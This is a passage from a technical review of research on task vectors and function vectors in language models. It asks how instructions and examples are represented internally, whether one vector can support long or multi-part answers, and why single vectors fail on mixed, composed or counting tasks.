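Another method gives a similar result. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of each attention head in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by a number between 0 and 1. They trained these numbers on five short tasks so that the model kept its accuracy when prompted with instructions but lost it when prompted with examples, or the reverse, and then tested a sixth task. Accuracy on the suppressed kind of prompt collapsed, while accuracy on the other kind often stayed close to normal. Accuracy with instructions held up well on three of the six tasks, and accuracy with examples on four.

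The separation was far from complete. Even when the training was meant to preserve the ability to follow instructions, accuracy on turning singular nouns into plurals fell from 98% to 21%. The "instructed" prompts also contained one worked example. Because the researchers trained the numbers to separate the two abilities, the result shows that the model can have one ability without the other, but it doesn't show which heads the model normally uses.

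Nam and colleagues also searched the same model ten times for the heads that support grammar questions from BIG-Bench. They found that 73% of heads were useful in at least one search, but fewer than 1% in all ten. Several sets of heads can apparently support the same task, so two lists of heads can differ even when the task is represented in the same way. Across four Llama models, about half of all heads supported maths problems, compared with about a quarter for grammar or CommonsenseQA. A list of 20 heads is likely to be even less complete for a benchmark such as BBH than for capitals.

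Instructions and examples also affect different parts of the prompt. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) asked base models to sort sentences into five emotions, and measured how easily a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to separate the emotions. Examples made the emotions easier to separate at the tokens of the sentence itself, where an instruction had little effect. At the last position, both helped, but examples helped more. The instruction still gave higher accuracy than five or fewer examples did. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute this to how well the internal categories align with the words the model can output. Their instruction listed all five permitted labels, which is the information that label-recognition heads seem to supply.

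A function vector may also be unable to reproduce everything an instruction does. Adding the vector applies the same shift to the model's activity for every input. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared this kind of shift with more flexible transformations in six models, three of which also process images. The shift made the models behave more as they would under the target instruction. But only a transformation that also mixed the dimensions of the activity came close to reproducing how the models arranged the inputs internally under that instruction.

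### Evidence for a shared representation

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024), Luo, Darrell and Bar reached the opposite conclusion about models that process both text and images. They extracted task vectors for six short tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from written examples, image examples and instructions. The vectors clustered by task, and vectors from text worked on image queries. In Idefics2, the best of the three models tested, vectors from written examples gave 51% accuracy on images, compared with 18% when the examples were put in the prompt instead. Averaging an instruction vector with an example vector reduced the number of examples needed.

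These results don't necessarily contradict those of Davidson and colleagues. A task vector is the whole state at one position, and different heads could write similar information into it. Luo and colleagues did not compare the heads involved.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Todd co-authored, is a more direct challenge. The paper translates each attention head's output into the words it promotes, then looks for heads whose words describe the task. For example, one head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "cities" and "towns" on country–capital prompts, whether the prompt contains an instruction or examples. Across 17 short tasks, an average of 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for both kinds of prompt. Inserting the heads' average output into a query with no instruction or examples also had a similar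 effect whether that output came from instruction prompts or example prompts.

Lexical task heads are mostly not function-vector heads, so a model may have a partly shared representation of a task that the function-vector method misses. Davidson and colleagues noted that their results can't rule out a shared representation.

The shared representation explains only part of the models' performance. Activating the heads recovered between 10% and 90% of it, depending on the task, and 12–50% on a few two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is. Yang, Li and colleagues used a loose criterion, counting a head if one of its top ten words described the task on at least 10% of prompts. The method suits tasks that a single word, such as "capital" or "opposite", can describe, but such a word is harder to find for an MMLU question about damage to a blood vessel during surgery.

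### From instructed short tasks to benchmarks

If changing the form of the prompt changes most of the top heads for naming capitals, we can't assume that heads found with examples will also be used on a benchmark that gives instructions. However, the evidence is far from covering MMLU and BBH. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are fairly simple, that their models are small, and that longer and more natural tasks remain untested. They also left out six classification tasks, including CommonsenseQA, the dataset most like MMLU, because the generated instructions often didn't specify the answer format.

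Multiple-choice format also changes the task representation, even when both prompts use examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, function vectors grouped by question format, and the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation, such as antonyms, were nearly perpendicular. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the word "salty" after a mixture of antonym and translation examples. The open-ended antonym vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket, the first character of an answer such as "(b)", by 53 points.

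However, three heads were in the top ten for all three formats tested (English, French and multiple choice), while six were in the top ten only for multiple choice. So a few heads found on open-ended short tasks may well matter on MMLU too, even if the vectors they produce don't transfer.

The right heads would be hard to find using MMLU itself, because each question states its own task. Replacing the line that introduces the question with a phrase about Toledo would remove very little information about the task, so heads would score low even if the model depended on them. Corrupting the question would remove both the task and the facts needed for the answer. An ablation avoids this problem, but would require testing the heads found with examples, those found with instructions and the lexical task heads separately, on the benchmark's usual prompt.

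## Can one vector carry a task with a long or many-part answer?

Researchers usually insert a vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the first token of its answer, whether the vector comes from examples or from an instruction. If the answer is "Lima" or the letter B, that first token is nearly the whole answer. Most MMLU and BBH answers are this short, but BBH's word-sorting task needs a list, and many everyday requests need a sentence or more.

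The vector can affect the rest of a long answer in only two ways. Attention heads in later layers can copy information from the changed position to the positions after it, and a different first word can change everything that follows, because the model continues from what it has already written. A vector could therefore succeed on a long answer without representing all of it, or get the first word right and still fail on the rest.

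### Tasks built from 3,096 instructions

*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) tested Hendel and colleagues' method on 3,096 tasks; the original study used 18. It derived its tasks from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with sample inputs and outputs written by an older OpenAI model. One instruction is to rewrite a sentence using hyperbole, so that "The house was very old" becomes "The house was older than the hills".

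A Qwen model selected instructions that allow at least 30 different inputs and have outputs that someone could check. This ruled out naming the largest city on a continent, for example, because there are too few continents. Qwen models then wrote at least 30 input–output pairs for each remaining instruction.

For each task, the researchers drew eight pairs at random, put seven in a few-shot prompt and kept one for testing. They extracted the task vector from this prompt, inserted it into a zero-shot prompt with the test input, and let the model write its answer. They repeated this ten times per task. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a judge model scored each response from 0 to 10 for format and again for correctness. For example, a wrong label on a classification task gets a high score for format but a low one for correctness.

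The model was Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. On a random 1,000 of the tasks, average correctness was highest with the vector at layer 15, near the middle, as on short tasks, but was still below 3 out of 10. Instructions to classify, convert or analyse something clearly benefited at layer 15, while results for editing and describing were about the same at every layer. Tikhonov and colleagues then used layer 15 for all tasks, which may have lowered scores on any that work better at another layer.

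Answers consistently scored higher for format than for correctness. The researchers suggest that the model may have known it had to choose from a set of classes without knowing what each one meant. This resembles the difference between recognising labels and choosing between them.

The paper gives examples of tasks on which the vector worked well and tasks on which it added little or nothing:

| Task | Input | No examples | With task vector | With seven examples |
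|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | a sentence about a dystopian novel | another English sentence about the novel | a correct French sentence that begins "Ce livre" | the same sentence, but with "Le roman" |
| Choose technology, business, travel or sports | World Cup football results | "A list of the" | Sports | Sports |
| Categorise by type | Banana, Pen, Shark | the three words, reordered | the three words, in three different orders | Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal |
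| Label the parts of speech | We love to travel in the summer. | the same sentence | the same sentence | We (pronoun) love (verb) to (adverb) ... |

The French translation is 12 words long, so length alone doesn't make a vector fail. In both failures, the model's answer begins with the right word, "Banana" or "We", which is also the first word of the few-shot answer. The model then keeps copying when it should add a category or a part of speech. A vector could therefore be adequate for the first token and still produce a useless response. Tikhonov and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common this kind of failure is.

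### How much the first word can do

Once the model has written "Ce livre", it will probably continue in French with or without a vector. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) describes the same effect when a vector steers text towards a chosen property. As the text grows, the words that already have the property become more influential, so adding the vector at full strength throughout may be too disruptive. The paper therefore compares keeping the vector's strength constant, adding the vector only at the first step, and reducing its strength at each step.

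Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured how much changing only the first word can achieve. For each task, they fit a linear map that calculates a new vector for each query from the model's state on that query. They add the vector after the last layer, so it can affect only the next token.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on English–French translation and on summarising news articles. The scores below measure how much the output overlaps with a reference text.

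| Method | Translation (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 28.4 | 22.9 |
| Map fitted to the first token, vector added there | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| Map fitted to all tokens, vector added at each one | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| Map fitted to the first token, vector added at each one | 17.2 | 21.0 |
| Few-shot prompt | 35.7 | 36.1 |

Changing only the first token closed 29% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance on translation and 24% on summaries. All of this gain must come from the model continuing from a better first token, because nothing else in its computation changed.

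Applying the first-token map at every step made both scores worse than using no vector, so a change that helps the model begin an answer can evidently harm the rest of it. Fitting the map to the whole answer avoided this harm but worked no better than changing only the first token. Changing only the first token did not help on maths problems with written reasoning.

A French translation must stay in French throughout, and the book reviews that Yang and colleagues steered had to keep to one sentiment. In such cases, the first few words already indicate how to continue. But many long answers have parts that differ from one another, so the beginning may give little indication of what comes next.

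### A record with several parts

To study an answer of this kind, Tikhonov and colleagues created descriptions of cars and had the model turn each one into a short record in JSON, a common format for structured data. One description advertises a red Rolls-Royce Cullinan in Sydney and also gives its engine, mileage, price and other details. The model should write:

`{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`

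Only the seven worked examples, not the description, show that the record should contain these three facts, in this order and under these names. The names "color", "city" and "model" are the record's keys, and "red", "Sydney" and "Cullinan" are its values.

The researchers measured the probability of the correct token at six points in the record, averaged over 100 pairs of a few-shot prompt and a test description. The correct beginning of the record must already have been in place at each point, since the model would almost never have written it unaided. They compared no intervention with two interventions at layer 15. In the first, they took the usual task vector from the arrow before the answer and inserted it at the arrow in the zero-shot prompt. In the second, they used a new "sub-task vector" at each point, taken from the matching position in the last example's record. Before "city",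 for instance, they replaced the state at the comma with the state at the comma that precedes "city" in the example.

| Token to predict | No vector | One task vector at the arrow | Sub-task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| the car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| the car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| the car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

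The single vector made almost no difference, while the sub-task vectors raised the probability at all six points. Even with these, the model would be unreliable. The six averages multiply to about 0.12, so a model sampling from these probabilities might get all six parts right only about one time in eight.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single vector. Each sub-task vector acts at the position that predicts the token being scored, but the single vector acts at the arrow, and the averages exclude the next token, which is the opening bracket and quotation mark. However, the researchers also published a more detailed test of one car, in which they tried every state from the example's record at every step. No state, including the arrow's own, made the model open the record correctly.

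The car's city and model are fairly predictable even without a vector, because by that point the text already contains a key, a value and another key. As with "Ce livre", the earlier words help the language model predict what comes next.

### Sub-tasks or just the next token?

Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that the model uses several task vectors, one for each sub-task. There is a simpler explanation for the keys. Just before "color" in the few-shot prompt, the model is about to write "color", so copying its state at that point may just copy the next word.

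Such states can contain upcoming words. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a single hidden state in GPT-J to predict tokens beyond the next one, and matched the model's output with more than 48% accuracy at some layers. Because every car record has the same keys, the increases to 0.81, 0.74 and 0.42 could come from a state that represents a sub-task or from one that holds only the next word. A better test would use keys that depend on the description, such as "dealer" for some cars and "owner" for others, and take the vector from a record with the other key.

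The results for the values are much better evidence, because the values in the example differ from the correct ones for the new input. One source state came just before "green", but the model wrote "red", the correct colour of the new car. Another came just before "Berlin" and produced the beginning of "Sydney". If these states had carried only the next word, the model would have written "green" and "Berlin". They seem to carry something closer to "give the colour", and the later layers find the colour in the description. The rise from 0.02 to 0.61 for the colour is the study's best support for sub-task vectors.

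In the detailed test of one car, the state from the punctuation after the key "color" restored the colour, but states from the same punctuation after "city" and "model" did not. The vector is therefore probably more specific than "fill in a value". But because the three facts always appear in the same order, the vector could represent "fill in the first value" instead of "give the colour". Changing the order of the keys would help to distinguish these.

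### Repeated tasks, lists and chains

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind built longer tasks from simple ones. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. They inserted one task vector at the colon just before the answer and scored each part of the answer separately.

| Kind of task | Input | Answer | What one vector supports |
|---|---|---|---|
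| Repeat one task | fall, everybody, intact | rise, nobody, broken | later words to some extent |
| Reverse a list | donut, sad, who | who, sad, donut | later words to some extent |
| Pick the first, middle and last words | dolphin, beyond, curtain, pillow, intuitive | dolphin, curtain, intuitive | the first word only |
| Chain different tasks | upper, Greece, artists | lower, Athens, artistes | the first answer only |

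Li and colleagues measured word-by-word accuracy only on inputs for which the model got the whole answer right with eight examples. Any drop in accuracy over the answer therefore reflects the vector, not the difficulty of the later parts. Accuracy still fell from one word to the next on many tasks. It fell most sharply on chains, where the model got almost nothing right with the vector after the first answer.

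The third version of the paper is milder about long answers than the second. It states that the vector's effect extends to later words "to some extent in many tasks", including repeated tasks and some list tasks.

Li and colleagues suggest that models divide a task into the smallest independent parts and form a usable representation of each part only when they need it. The words already written probably matter too. Once the model has answered "fall" with "rise", the text contains an example of an antonym, and starting with the last word of a list suggests reversing it. But a reader couldn't tell from "lower" that the next answer should be a capital city, or from "dolphin" that the middle word comes next. One vector thus keeps working longest on the tasks that a reader could most easily continue from the first word. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is compatible with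 their own.

Li and colleagues tested whether the information about later parts appears later in the prompt. In the chains, a comma separates one answer from the next. They replaced the state at that comma in a zero-shot prompt with the state at the matching comma in a prompt with eight examples. Gemma 3 then got the next answer right 30–46% of the time, and Qwen3 did so 20–29% of the time. When they instead inserted the state from the colon at the comma, accuracy was at most 0.4%. The state from the matching comma helped with only one answer, and accuracy on any remaining answers was below 2%.

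These chains are stronger evidence for sub-task vectors than the JSON keys, because their answers vary with the input. If the source prompts had different queries, as in the main experiments, copying the next word would usually have produced a wrong answer. Accuracy is still lower than with single-task vectors. Li and colleagues suggest the model may need information from both the colon and the comma.

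The state at the colon depends somewhat on what comes later. In Gemma 3 27B, vectors for antonyms alone and for antonyms at the start of a chain formed separate but nearby clusters. The model seems to represent the two situations differently, but the difference isn't enough to make it perform the rest of the chain.

A task vector overwrites whatever was at its position, which could destroy information the model would use later. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the main tests with function vectors, which are added to the existing state. In Qwen3, these too worked almost only at the colon before the answer, and mostly supported only the first part of a chain. Overwriting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the decline. They could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3, and suspect that the model's normalisation and the growing size of its residual stream make the added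 signal too weak.

### Readable and transferable information

Information about a task is readable if a classifier can identify the task from a model's internal state, and transferable if copying that state makes the model do the task. Li and colleagues used prompts that label queries "Q:" and answers "A:". After one complete example, the task was readable at almost every formatting token, but transferable mainly from the colon just before the answer.

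The classifiers did well even on nine list tasks that all drew on the same words, so differences in vocabulary, such as the rarity of country names in antonym prompts, probably don't fully explain their success. But copying the state of a "Q", an "A", a line break or the colon after "Q" to the same token in a zero-shot prompt had almost no effect on most tasks. Most of the exceptions were probably tasks whose answer begins with the first word of the input.

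The different tokens seem to hold largely the same readable information about the task. In Gemma 3 27B, classifiers trained only on the other formatting tokens also recognised tasks at the colon before the answer. They were right 75% of the time for list tasks and always right for the other tasks, compared with about 3% for guessing. The colon must therefore also contain something that makes the model act on the task.

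The result also depends on where the state is inserted. When Li and colleagues took the state at the colon after "Q" and inserted it at the colon before the answer, it partly restored some tasks. Inserting it at its original position did little. A state may therefore contain information the model could use even if a transfer fails.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on eight simple tasks. A classifier could always identify the task from the model's state at the last token of the final example. But replacing that state with one from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any of its 28 layers. Replacing the states at all the examples' answers made it switch in up to 94% of cases for one pair of tasks, though the average over 56 pairs was 17%. Despite the paper's title, these results don't contradict Hendel and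 colleagues, because Cheng and Zhang did not replace the state at the token just before the answer.

Models can also fail to use other kinds of information in their internal states. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models long sequences of neighbouring words. The models' internal states came to reflect the grid. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. On the smallest grid, open models reached only about 40% accuracy. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so these models could learn the rule but made little use of their own representation of the grid.

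For MMLU and BBH, a classifier's success would therefore be weak evidence of a task representation. The classifier could detect from a model's activity that the model is reading a law question, or a puzzle about swapped balls, even if that activity doesn't help the model answer.

A task can also transfer badly when its answer is a single word. The two counting tasks that transferred poorly in Gemma 3 also transferred poorly in Qwen3. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track a running state, which one vector may not capture or reactivate. But in Qwen3, English–French translation and choosing the first of five words were also hard to transfer, and choosing the first word needs no running count. Part of the problem may therefore come from the extraction method or from theoretical limits on what one vector can express.

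### What changing more positions adds

Tikhonov and colleagues and Li and colleagues mostly changed one token at one layer, so a failed change could mean that the information is missing or that it is spread over several positions or layers. Tikhonov and colleagues also used only one model and relied on a model judge, which may be biased. Li and colleagues used several models and exact matching, but their tasks are simple and divide neatly into parts. They warn that their findings may not extend to natural language, where the parts of a task can be hard to separate.

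Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, made changes at many positions at once. They start from the fact that examples affect a head's output in two ways: they draw attention away from the rest of the prompt, and they contribute information of their own. For each head,

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u$ is the head's output in the few-shot prompt, $u'$ is its output without attention to the examples, $w$ is the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is the examples' contribution to the output. Xiong and colleagues average $w$ and $b$ over other queries. They then run the model on a zero-shot prompt and apply the averages in every layer, at the input and template tokens and at each answer token as it is generated. They call the result a task operator. Its effect depends on the query because $w$ multiplies the head's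 current output.

Two of the tasks, Reverse and Deduplicate, depend heavily on the details of the input sequence. The table shows accuracy on 128 test items per task. No model got any item right without examples.

| Model and task | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Reverse | 1.6% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Reverse | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
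| Llama 3.2 3B, Reverse | 0.8% | 1.6% | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Reverse | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, Deduplicate | 0.0% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, Deduplicate | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Deduplicate | 2.3% | 2.3% | 24.2% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Deduplicate | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% | 37.5% |

Task vectors recovered little of the few-shot accuracy on either task. Function vectors mostly did badly too, but they recovered 68% and 74% of it on Deduplicate in the two Qwen models. So even on this kind of task, a single vector can sometimes recover most of the few-shot accuracy. The task operator came much closer to few-shot accuracy in most cases, and exceeded it on Reverse in both Llama models.

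To find out which positions matter, Xiong and colleagues restricted the operator in Qwen3 4B to the words of the prompt template, which are the same for every query. Accuracy stayed at 67.2% on translation but fell from 39.1% to 7.8% on Reverse and from 17.2% to 9.4% on Deduplicate. Leaving out only the input's tokens hurt Reverse most, while leaving out the answer's tokens hurt Deduplicate most. For Reverse, the examples apparently change how the model processes the input, which a vector at the last token of the prompt comes too late to do.

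These results look less favourable to a single vector than those of Li and colleagues, who found that a single vector could partly support reversing a list. Scoring may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues gave credit for each correct word, and a score that counted only complete answers would be much lower.

A task operator contains separate numbers for every head at many positions, so it is far from compact. But its success shows that much of the examples' effect on these tasks can be stored and reused even when one vector captures little of it. In BBH's word-sorting task, as in Reverse, the whole answer depends on the details of the input list. A single vector would probably do badly on it, though none of these studies tested this.

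## Why might one vector be too little for a harder task?

A single vector recovered little of the few-shot accuracy on reversing a list, and it hardly affected any part of the car records that Tikhonov and colleagues tested. Three explanations are plausible. A vector may hold too little information to specify the mapping from inputs to answers. Vectors for simple operations may not combine into one that works for a compound task. Or the answer may depend on something that changes as the model reads, such as a running total, which a vector added at the end of the prompt comes too late to affect.

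### Limited capacity

Dong and colleagues conjecture that a task vector acts like one example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In the original version of their paper, the vector is a weighted sum of the examples. In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, they describe it more loosely, as one representative example distilled from the examples in the prompt.

The limit follows from a simplified model of attention. Represent each input and each answer as a vector. Given examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x$, a single simplified attention layer predicts a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Apart from a constant, this is the same as multiplying the query by a matrix:

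$$\hat y = W x, \qquad W = \sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top$$

Suppose the task is to swap the case of a letter. Let $a = (1, 0)$ and $A = (0, 1)$, and let the prompt contain both a → A and A → a. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns $a$ into $A$ and $A$ into $a$. Its rank, the number of independent directions its outputs can take, is two. Now blend the two examples equally into one. The blended input is $(½, ½)$ and so is the blended answer, which gives

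$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} ½ \\ ½ \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} ½ & ½ \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} ¼ & ¼ \\ ¼ & ¼ \end{pmatrix}$$

The output is $(¼, ¼)$ for both $a$ and $A$, so it doesn't determine which case the model should produce. Other weights don't solve the problem, because a matrix built from one example has rank one and can only output multiples of that example's answer.

Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can map $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie along one direction, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must give $x$ back, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

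To test this on Llama 7B, they took one-way tasks that task vectors handle well and mixed each with its reverse. A prompt for the mixed task might contain both "hello → bonjour" and "merci → thanks". Each prompt had ten examples.

| Task | Forward: examples / vector | Reverse: examples / vector | Mixed: examples / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
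| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |

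Across all eight mixed tasks, the vector kept only 51–67% of the few-shot accuracy, compared with 69–101% on the one-way versions. Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, as Dong and colleagues predicted, since these tasks correspond to $y = x$ and $y = -x$. Results on three of the eight mixed tasks are less informative because few-shot accuracy was itself below 60%. The clearest result is for swapping upper and lower case, which the model did perfectly from examples. With the vector, it still produced the right letter but often in the wrong case.

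Taken literally, the rank argument would also rule out a task that the vector does well. A rank-one matrix can't map 26 small letters to 26 different capitals, yet the vector scored 0.91 on that task. The language model must get the letter's identity from the query and its own knowledge, so the vector supplies only something like "make it upper case". If so, one vector is enough for a one-way task, but not for one where the right case depends on the input. This explanation fits the errors, but it is less rigorous than the proof.

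Another possible explanation is the way a task vector is extracted, from a prompt that ends with a dummy query. If the dummy is "c", the state at the last arrow may already contain "make it upper case", which is wrong for about half of the test letters. In the antonym and copying tasks, the same operation is right for every query, so this explanation also predicts that those tasks are exceptions. Training a vector on the mixed task would help distinguish the two explanations, because a trained vector doesn't depend on a dummy query.

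Another result fits the idea of a blended example well. In Llama 13B, Dong and colleagues compared a task vector without examples to ordinary prompts with one to four examples. The vector scored about the same as one example on factual tasks (68.8% against 69.5%) and about the same as three on grammatical changes (85.2% against 84.0%). On the mixed tasks, it scored between one example (44.8%) and two (56.5%). A blend could easily be more useful than one random example, but the vector did not come close to replacing all ten.

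A single vector can hold more task information than the usual extraction methods put into it. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector directly on the correct answers for each of seven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and several kinds of classification. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the trained 4,096-number vector at the last token of the middle layer gave an average accuracy of 83.5%, slightly above the few-shot prompt. At the same place, an extracted task vector gave 37.8% and a function vector 37.3%. But none of the seven tasks mixes two directions, so the result doesn't refute the rank argument.

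*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves a related theorem about the space spanned by the vectors of the tasks a model has learned. If the correct predictions for a family of new tasks vary in more independent ways than this space has dimensions, states in the space can't represent those tasks accurately. Even the best combination of known task vectors could then fail on an unfamiliar task.

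### Imperfect composition

Many harder tasks combine simpler ones. To name the capital of the last country in a list, for example, the model has to select the last country and then recall its capital. If function vectors represented these operations separately, a researcher could build a vector for the compound task by vector arithmetic.

Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of five items. They extracted one vector for giving the capital of the first country, one for copying the last item, and one for copying the first item. Then they calculated

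$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

If each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that changes it, subtracting the third vector removes "first" and "copy" and leaves "last" and "capital". The table compares this composed vector with one extracted from examples of the compound task. Both vectors are applied to GPT-J on prompts without examples.

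| Applied to the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter only | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the product's company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Turn present into past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Turn singular into plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
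| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The composed vector did better than the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, though by only one point on plurals. On three tasks it also beat the ten examples. These results suggest that the model partly separates selecting an item from changing it, as Todd and colleagues propose. They also show that when an extracted vector does poorly, a different single vector can sometimes do better.

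Composing made results worse only on the French task. On past tenses and plurals, the model was almost perfect when given examples, but both vectors reached less than a third of that accuracy. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't explain why these compound tasks are hard for a vector.

Combining two changes to the same word is a harder test than combining a selection with a change. In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained vectors for antonyms, synonyms and translation in Llama 3 8B, using ten examples of each. They compared the sum of two vectors with a single vector trained on the compound task.

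| Compound task | Sum of two vectors | One vector trained on the compound |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, in French | 32% | 55% |
| Antonym, in German | 24% | 55% |
| Synonym, in French | 64% | 77% |
| Synonym, in German | 60% | 78% |

The synonym results probably overstate how well composition works. The vector for English synonyms alone scored only 35%, yet giving a synonym in French appeared easier, perhaps because a plain translation of the original word often matches the expected answer. The antonym results avoid this problem, and they show a loss of 23 to 31 points when two vectors are added. The retrained vector had the same size and acted at the same place, so the loss comes from adding the vectors, not from a lack of room in one vector.

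Yang and colleagues added a trained vector for translating English into French to one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones. With the sum, the model made changes such as "actor" to "actrice" more accurately than it did with a few-shot prompt.

A vector can't be expected to do much better than the model does with the examples themselves, and sometimes the model does badly even with them. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models ten examples of two-step tasks, such as naming the year a book's author was born. They counted only questions on which the model could do each step separately. Llama 3 3B still failed 20–100% of the two-step questions, depending on the task. On a set of four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters.

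Khandelwal and Pavlick also decoded the residual stream at each layer into the words it promotes. When the model had to give the Spanish antonym of an English word, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. When it had to go from a film to its director's year of birth, the director's name never appeared, even when the answer was right. The model seems to have gone directly from film to year. If so, a vector for "name the director" may have no separate step to trigger, and adding the vectors for the two steps could fail even though the model can do the compound task.

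The presence of an intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy. A model can succeed with or without one, and it can use different methods for similar tasks, such as adding 10 and then doubling versus adding 100 and then doubling.

Negation is a more natural example of a task with several parts. To understand "I do not call customer service often", a reader has to notice "not" and work out which words it applies to, here "call customer service often". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tests the two parts separately in GPT-J and Qwen3 4B, on sentences from real reviews. For the second part, the negation word is marked in the input, and the model has to give the affected words in several formats, including copying them out, bracketing them, or giving only the last one.

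Like Todd and colleagues, they tested each vector only on questions the model answered correctly with ten examples. The best vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 4B for finding the negation word, and between 0% and 50% for finding the affected words. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors here.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that answers of several words may be harder for a vector, or that the models may not grasp the idea of scope from examples. Answer length doesn't fully explain the result, because vectors also did poorly when the task was to give only the last affected word. Nor does a failure to grasp scope, because with ten examples Qwen3 4B copied the affected words correctly 76% of the time, more often than it gave the right antonym (65%). The success on negation words is also less impressive than it looks, because a simple baseline found them as often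 as the models did with examples. For that task, the vector may only have to carry something like "copy the word *not*", whereas the scope depends on the structure of each sentence.

### Running state

In some tasks, each new item changes what the model has to keep track of, such as the total when counting, or who holds which ball in the ball puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, studied the simplest case, in which the model has to count a row of identical items.

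They tested 205 models on counting the items in rows of increasing length. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it no longer gives the exact number more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although many of these models can read texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Accuracy typically falls abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the model's capacity.

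How far a model can count depends partly on the symbols used. One leading model counted the letter *a* up to 89 when the items were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the items, differences between models still accounted for 77% of the variation.

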